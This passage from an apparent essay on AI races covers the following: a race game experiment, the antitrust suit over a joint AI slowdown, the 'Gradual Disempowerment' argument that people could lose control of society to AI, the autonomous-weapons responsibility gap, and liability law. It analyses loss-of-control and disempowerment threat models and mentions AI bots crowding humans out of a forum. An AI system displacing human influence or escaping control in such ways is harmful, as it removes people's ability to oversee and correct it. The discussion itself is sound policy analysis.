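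The model assumes a single race for a single prize, and it leaves out a lot, including lawsuits against the winner and customers who refuse to buy from it. It fits ordinary robots poorly. Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, lost its race through carelessness. California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. The model is more plausible for superintelligence, where developers may believe that whoever comes second has lost for good.

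Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed how 338 participants played a two-person version of such a race. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when that risk could reach 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. Those findings still need to be tested with new data. The players were also risking only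 their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer puts other people at risk.

Governments can race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the model, which outcome occurs depends largely on enmity. At *e* = 0.5, a firm whose rival takes full care scores 0.75 by doing the same and about 0.70 by taking less care.

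### An accusation and a lawsuit

In November 2026 a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accused Anthropic of joining such a race while claiming to be safe. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and calls the company "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement appeared the day before the company's shares went on sale. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the organisers' own newsletter, reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

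Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be in the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also published an essay in September asking the whole industry to slow down together. That position fits the payoff table, in which a firm that pauses alone gets the worst score while its rival carries on. But the case for joining the race depends on the careful firm staying careful under pressure, and dropping a promise to pause is evidence that the pressure works. The signatures are weaker evidence, because they come from people who want AI built as fast as possible, people who want it stopped, and founders of other AI companies.

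A joint slowdown also has legal problems. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

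The plaintiffs don't mind if a company slows down by itself or asks Congress for regulation, but they object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down. In the table, each firm could choose its own row or column, but the two could not agree on the top left cell. Laws against such agreements exist for a good reason, since firms that agree to go slower for safety could also use the agreement to keep prices up and newcomers out. Amodei anticipated this difficulty in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work need not wait for a waiver. The Trump administration is unsympathetic, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption.

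### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of society without a crash or a race to superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen through many small and sensible decisions to let machines do the work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
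2. AI and robots will be able to replace people in more and more of these roles.
3. Firms and states that replace people will outcompete those that don't.
4. The less these institutions need people, the less influence people have over them.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
6. People may eventually be unable to regain their influence, or even to secure what they need to live.

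No step requires a machine to disobey. An obedient factory robot weakens a strike, and an obedient police robot will fire on a crowd if ordered to. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting demonstrators and joined them, and the Tsar fell within days. A ruler with robot troops wouldn't face that risk. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent for the fourth step, since governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. Hammond and colleagues mention a much smaller case, in which AI bots meant to improve an online forum talked mostly to each other and pushed the human members aside.

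One objection is that well-aligned machines would prevent this. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, it would warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that good advice is enough, because the problem is competition. A shopkeeper may understand that automation weakens workers in general and still have to automate or close.

The claim that people lose their rights when they stop being useful is also doubtful. Pensioners and children do little paid work, yet many countries protect them and spend heavily on them. This is a serious counterexample to any simple version of the fourth step. But pensioners can vote, and both groups have relatives who work, pay taxes and care about them. It is less clear whether people would keep their rights if hardly anybody's work mattered.

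Narayanan and Kapoor expect instead that more and more human jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI. That would preserve people's influence if the supervisors understood what they were approving. Other critics point out that machines which obey their owners don't take power for themselves. In their view, the danger is that a few people gain power over everyone else, and societies already have some experience of resisting that through taxes, elections and the break-up of monopolies.

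The dispute became less academic in 2026, when people in the AI industry argued publicly over handing authority to machines. Dean Ball refused to treat a handover as inevitable, which is a useful reply to Kulveit and colleagues because competition can make a handover hard to refuse without making it inevitable. Nobody has yet measured the whole process. The first three steps describe pressures that already exist, but the sixth is a forecast of something that has never happened.

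### When the user is an army

A maker's good conduct also does little to restrain a buyer. Someone can alter a robot, as Vanderelst and Winfield did by changing one line of code, or use it for something its maker never wanted. In April 2022 DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine to keep its products out of the fighting. Both armies kept using them to find targets and drop grenades. States can also order weapons openly, which the British principles allow for national security.

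When nobody intends a harm, it can be hard to say who is to blame. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had classed the plane as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A board of inquiry, whose findings Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad. It also found that the jet's identification equipment probably wasn't working, that the battery lacked a communications link that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace, and that the crew's training and rules for firing had contributed.

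The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn will make such cases worse. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. The makers and operator of a learning machine may be unable to do either, so there may be nobody to fairly blame. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

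Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters much. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict it has already done something blameworthy, like a driver who sets off in a car with bad brakes. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have many flexible ways of holding each other responsible, and can still use them when machines are involved. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that sometimes nobody will be to blame. They argue that the same is true when a carefully built bridge collapses, and that the important thing is to set a strict limit on how often a weapon may fail and to share the risk fairly.

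Part of this dispute is about two kinds of responsibility, liability for compensation and moral blame. Bryson's number plate can identify someone who has to pay compensation, and the law can make that person pay without proving moral fault. But neither can make someone blameworthy if nobody did wrong. Compensation would have been some help to the families of the Tornado crew, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, which is about blame.

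### What law and coordination can add

Governments can deal with the fleet as a whole. In November 2026, after incidents in roadworks on Highway 101, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A firm could make the same decision, but it would lose money and might wait too long. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor has asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and major events. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes a proposal in Congress to set federal standards to keep the cars out of the way of emergency crews.

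Smith recalls that a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport in late 2024, a year before the San Francisco blackout, and that the government has since disbanded the committee. Smith wants plans that account for failed phone networks and overwhelmed remote staff, and that involve local officials, because they often know the most but have the least power. Regulators could also require pauses like the one that helped in 2010, or make operators update their fleets in stages.

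Law can also change the payoffs. If it required full care from both firms in the race, each would score 0.50 instead of 0.40, so both careful and selfish firms have reason to want a stricter rule, as long as it also binds their rivals. A voluntary code can't guarantee that. A legal rule works only if inspectors can tell how much care a firm is taking, and they can check a robot arm's stopping distance much more easily than an AI model's goals.

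Liability gives firms a reason to look even for dangers that no rule mentions, but Hammond and colleagues identify two obstacles to applying it to AI agents. Liability often depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and courts have had few chances to decide what developers and users should expect of an AI agent. It may also be unclear how to divide responsibility when several agents cause harm together. Existing law addresses the second problem through joint and several liability. If robots from three firms together cause $9 million of damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one firm, which must then recover the others' shares. Each firm therefore has a reason to check how its robots behave around other firms' machines.

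The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the firm is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, and even that sum couldn't compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. Society has to prevent accidents on that scale, which may require competitors to share information about failures and agree on limits. A government could openly permit and supervise such talks, which would also address much of the chatbot subscribers' complaint. But no single government can bind foreign developers, and a state that fears losing a military race may be reluctant to restrain its own.
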